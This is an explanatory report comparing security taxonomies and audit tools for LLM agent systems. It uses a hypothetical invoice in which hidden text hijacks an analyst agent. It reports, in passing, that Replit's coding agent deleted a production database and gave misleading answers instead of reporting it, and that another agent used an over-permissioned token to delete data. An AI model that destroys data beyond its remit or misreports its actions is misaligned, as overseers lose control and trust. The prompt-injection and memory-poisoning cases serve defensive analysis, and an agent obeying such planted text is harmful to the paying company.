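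The ranking combines a vote by practitioners, which carries three quarters of the weight, with data on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to defend against it. Another possible reason is that these databases mostly record flaws in products, and a company that pays a fraudulent invoice has little reason to report it there. It is not possible to tell from the counts which explanation is right.

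Practitioners ranked misinformation, meaning false but credible output, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti links the gap to agents, which can act on a wrong answer before anyone reads it.

### ATLAS, MAESTRO and NIST

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both sort attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim at one stage) and technique (a way of achieving that aim). ATLAS includes techniques for indirect prompt injection, for poisoning an agent's context and for running up a victim's costs. A tester can combine several techniques to rehearse a whole attack. A loop that starts with a developer's mistake doesn't fit naturally into ATLAS, because it involves no attacker.

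MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, is a procedure for finding threats. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. An analyst lists the threats to each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. This last step suits graphs because a poisoned document in the data layer may cause damage when the framework layer lacks a bound. However, two analysts may produce different lists for the same system.

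The US standards agency NIST has published the AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations assign responsibility for risks and manage them, and the report AI 100-2, which classifies attacks on machine learning. Neither focuses on agents. NIST has since asked the public for information on agent security. One response, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), compares 16 existing frameworks.

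Microsoft's taxonomy (2026) is more specific about what happens during a run. It lists "session context contamination", in which data that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. The hidden sentence that the Checker copies into `notes` would fit this description.

### One poisoned invoice under each scheme

Suppose an invoice contains hidden text, and the Analyst obeys it by writing a false account number. The Checker objects and quotes the text in `notes`, and the router sends the invoice back. After 39 such rounds, the Checker clears the invoice on the 40th pass. An employee approves it and the Payer sends the money. The run has made 81 model calls instead of three. One reasonable classification is:

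| Scheme | The hidden text | The long loop | The wrong payment |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OWASP, agents | ASI01 Goal Hijack, ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | No entry of its own | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| OWASP, LLM applications | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM07 Misinformation |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection | Cost harvesting, if the attacker intended it | Financial harm |
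| MAESTRO | Data operations layer | Agent frameworks layer | A threat that crosses layers |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | Loss of availability | Loss of integrity |
| CWE | CWE-1427, unsafe input in prompts | CWE-834, excessive iteration | No close match |
| CVE | None | None | None |

The problem in each column needs a different repair. Limiting the loop to three rounds would end it, but a false account number would still get through if the Checker cleared it on the first pass. Taking the account number from the supplier register would protect the payment but leave the loop running. A developer who classifies the whole event as prompt injection may buy a filter and make neither repair.

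The classification also changes if the invoice contains a false account number but no instructions. The prompt injection entries then no longer apply, although the company loses the same amount of money. The nearest entry in OWASP's list is misinformation, and Singh and colleagues found no equivalent for it in CWE.

### Causes and effects in the same list

OWASP's agentic list mixes causes, such as memory poisoning and supply chain vulnerabilities, with effects, such as cascading failures, which describe how far a problem spreads. Snyk's training lesson *Cascading Failures* classifies a problem with one compromised agent or input by its cause and reserves ASI08, OWASP's entry for cascading failures, for a defect that spreads across agents, sessions or domains.

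Snyk gives an invented example in which an update makes a cloud service report processor use in the wrong unit. A planning agent reads 3–8% instead of 30–80% and recommends removing servers. A security agent finds no rule against this, and a deployment agent removes them. Requests fail before they can trigger alerts, so a monitoring agent reports that things have improved. The planner saves the result in memory as a success. Restoring the servers isn't enough, because the planner would read its memory and recommend the same cuts again.

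By Snyk's test, the poisoned invoice above is probably not a cascading failure, because the harm stayed within one payment. If the Analyst had saved the false number and used it for the supplier's next 12 invoices, the failure would probably count as cascading. SC Media reports that OWASP lists visible symptoms of a cascade, including rapid spread and movement between customers' systems. Neither Snyk's test nor the OWASP list has a numerical threshold, but a reproduction number, like the one researchers use for false claims and self-copying prompts, could provide one.

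The overlap is visible in Sotiropoulos's slides, which explain how cascading failures and memory poisoning work in almost the same words. Insecure communication also overlaps with other entries. Its short definition includes messages whose meaning nobody has validated, so it could cover a deceived Reader that passes on a false number in a properly signed message. Two analysts could therefore count the same incidents and get different totals for each entry.

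An incident's label can also suggest that the agent had a motive. Sotiropoulos files the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent under Rogue Agents, partly because the agent reportedly gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The PocketOS deletion could go there too, or under Identity and Privilege Abuse, because the agent found a token with too many permissions. The second label identifies a problem the company can fix, whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour.

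### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues published their comparison in March 2026. They compiled a technical description of agent systems and had a language model search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI reviewed the candidates for accuracy and relevance. The final taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories. The researchers scored each framework's coverage of every threat on a three-point scale.

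OWASP's agentic work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office did best on development and operation. Non-determinism had the lowest average score, 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Both are below 2, the minimum Nguyen and colleagues would expect. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

OWASP's 65.3% is hard to reconcile with another finding, that no framework covers a majority of any category. The conflict would be smaller if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the expected minimum, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

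Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different results, including different routes through a graph. The frameworks include little about it, perhaps because it is neither an attack nor a coding fault, but it weakens every test. If the Checker wrongly clears 5% of fraudulent invoices, ten test runs on fraudulent invoices have a 60% chance of revealing no error (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

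The scores are the researchers' judgements, and the choice of threats affects them. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from those that NIST's publications already covered, so any NIST document among the 16 started at a disadvantage. Some threats also overlap. One entry concerns tools that run invisibly across several types of interface, including inline suggestions, and another concerns only those behind inline suggestions, so a framework with no advice on invisible tools would lose marks twice. The comparison is more useful for finding subjects that frameworks neglect than for choosing between two frameworks with similar scores.

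### From a catalogue to an audit

A catalogue entry becomes useful to a developer when someone checks whether the problem exists in a particular system. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, automated this for agents whose source code is available. Their tool works before deployment:

1. It builds a graph of the agent's components, with edges for calls, data and control.
2. It attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes. Some come from public vulnerability databases, and others from a scan by Claude Code with ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's agentic list. It also records the agent's existing safeguards.
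3. It looks for paths from a place where outside input enters to a sensitive operation, such as running code.
4. It writes a test input for each path, places it in a realistic conversation of several turns and runs the agent with its safeguards on. A weakness counts only if the run causes an actual security violation.

For the invoice graph, such a path would begin with an incoming email and end at `bank.pay`, with the verdict and the person's approval as safeguards. Lv and colleagues describe a similar case in the coding agent Aider, in which one model plans changes and another carries them out. A setting in the code turned off the check on the planner's output, so the second model received the output without that check.

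AgentLens found 44 vulnerabilities in five popular open-source agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Twelve of the reported issues have received CVE numbers. AgentLens examined an average of 14 paths per agent, and about 63% of them led to a confirmed vulnerability. An audit took 40 minutes on average. On Langflow, it found 11 vulnerabilities, compared with three for AgentFuzz, an earlier testing tool. Agent Audit, which only analyzes the code, reported none that the researchers could confirm.

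These results are good evidence that the 44 flaws are real, because each one caused a violation in a running agent. They do not show how many flaws the tool missed. A path that passes with one test input may fail with another, especially when the agent can behave differently on each run.

After an incident, auditors also need to reconstruct what happened. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes Agent-BOM for this, named after the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Agent-BOM is a graph with two layers. One records the agent's models, tools and stored memory, and the other records the goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions of each run. Edges between the layers show, for example, which memory entry influenced which action.

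Each audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts. In the invoice graph, a rule could start from a payment to an account not in the register. The auditor would trace `account` back through the Analyst to the email, then trace the email's influence forward to `notes`, checkpoints and other payments. The fourth part is a judgement on the recorded facts, such as whether the approver knew the account was new.

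Li and colleagues wrote rules for OWASP's ten agentic risks and tested them in OpenClaw on four attack scenarios that covered all ten. The scenarios included poisoned memory that took effect in a later session and an attack that spread between agents. Agent-BOM reconstructed the chain of events in each. With only four scenarios, which the researchers chose themselves, the tests can show that the method works but not how often it would miss an attack or flag a harmless action. The graph also relies partly on a model's written reasoning, which may not be the real cause of its decision.

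Both tools take some of their rules from the same list, so both may miss risks that the list omits. A team worried about endless loops would need to add its own rule or use a tool such as IAL-Scan, which looks directly for missing bounds.

### Probabilities, losses and proof

No catalogue gives the probability that a risk will cause harm in a particular system. OWASP's 6,639 classified incidents come without a count of the applications that were running, so nobody can turn them into a rate. The rankings do not measure losses either, so a company cannot use the difference between first and sixth place to decide what to spend. At a company that processes 10,000 invoices a year, one successful fraud might cost $20,000, while one invoice in 100 might start a loop that wastes $0.50. The fraud would then cost 400 times as much as all the loops together. At a company with large model bills and strict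 payment controls, the loops could cost more than fraud.

A recommendation in a catalogue also does not prove that a safeguard works. Sotiropoulos's slides recommend that a person approve each action and that messages be signed, but people often approve dangerous commands, and a deceived agent can sign a false statement. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken on the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to turn such guidance into controls that operate while an agent runs. The announcement contains no test results. A company can get more direct evidence by putting its own graph through the dummy-account test described earlier, with each safeguard on and then off.
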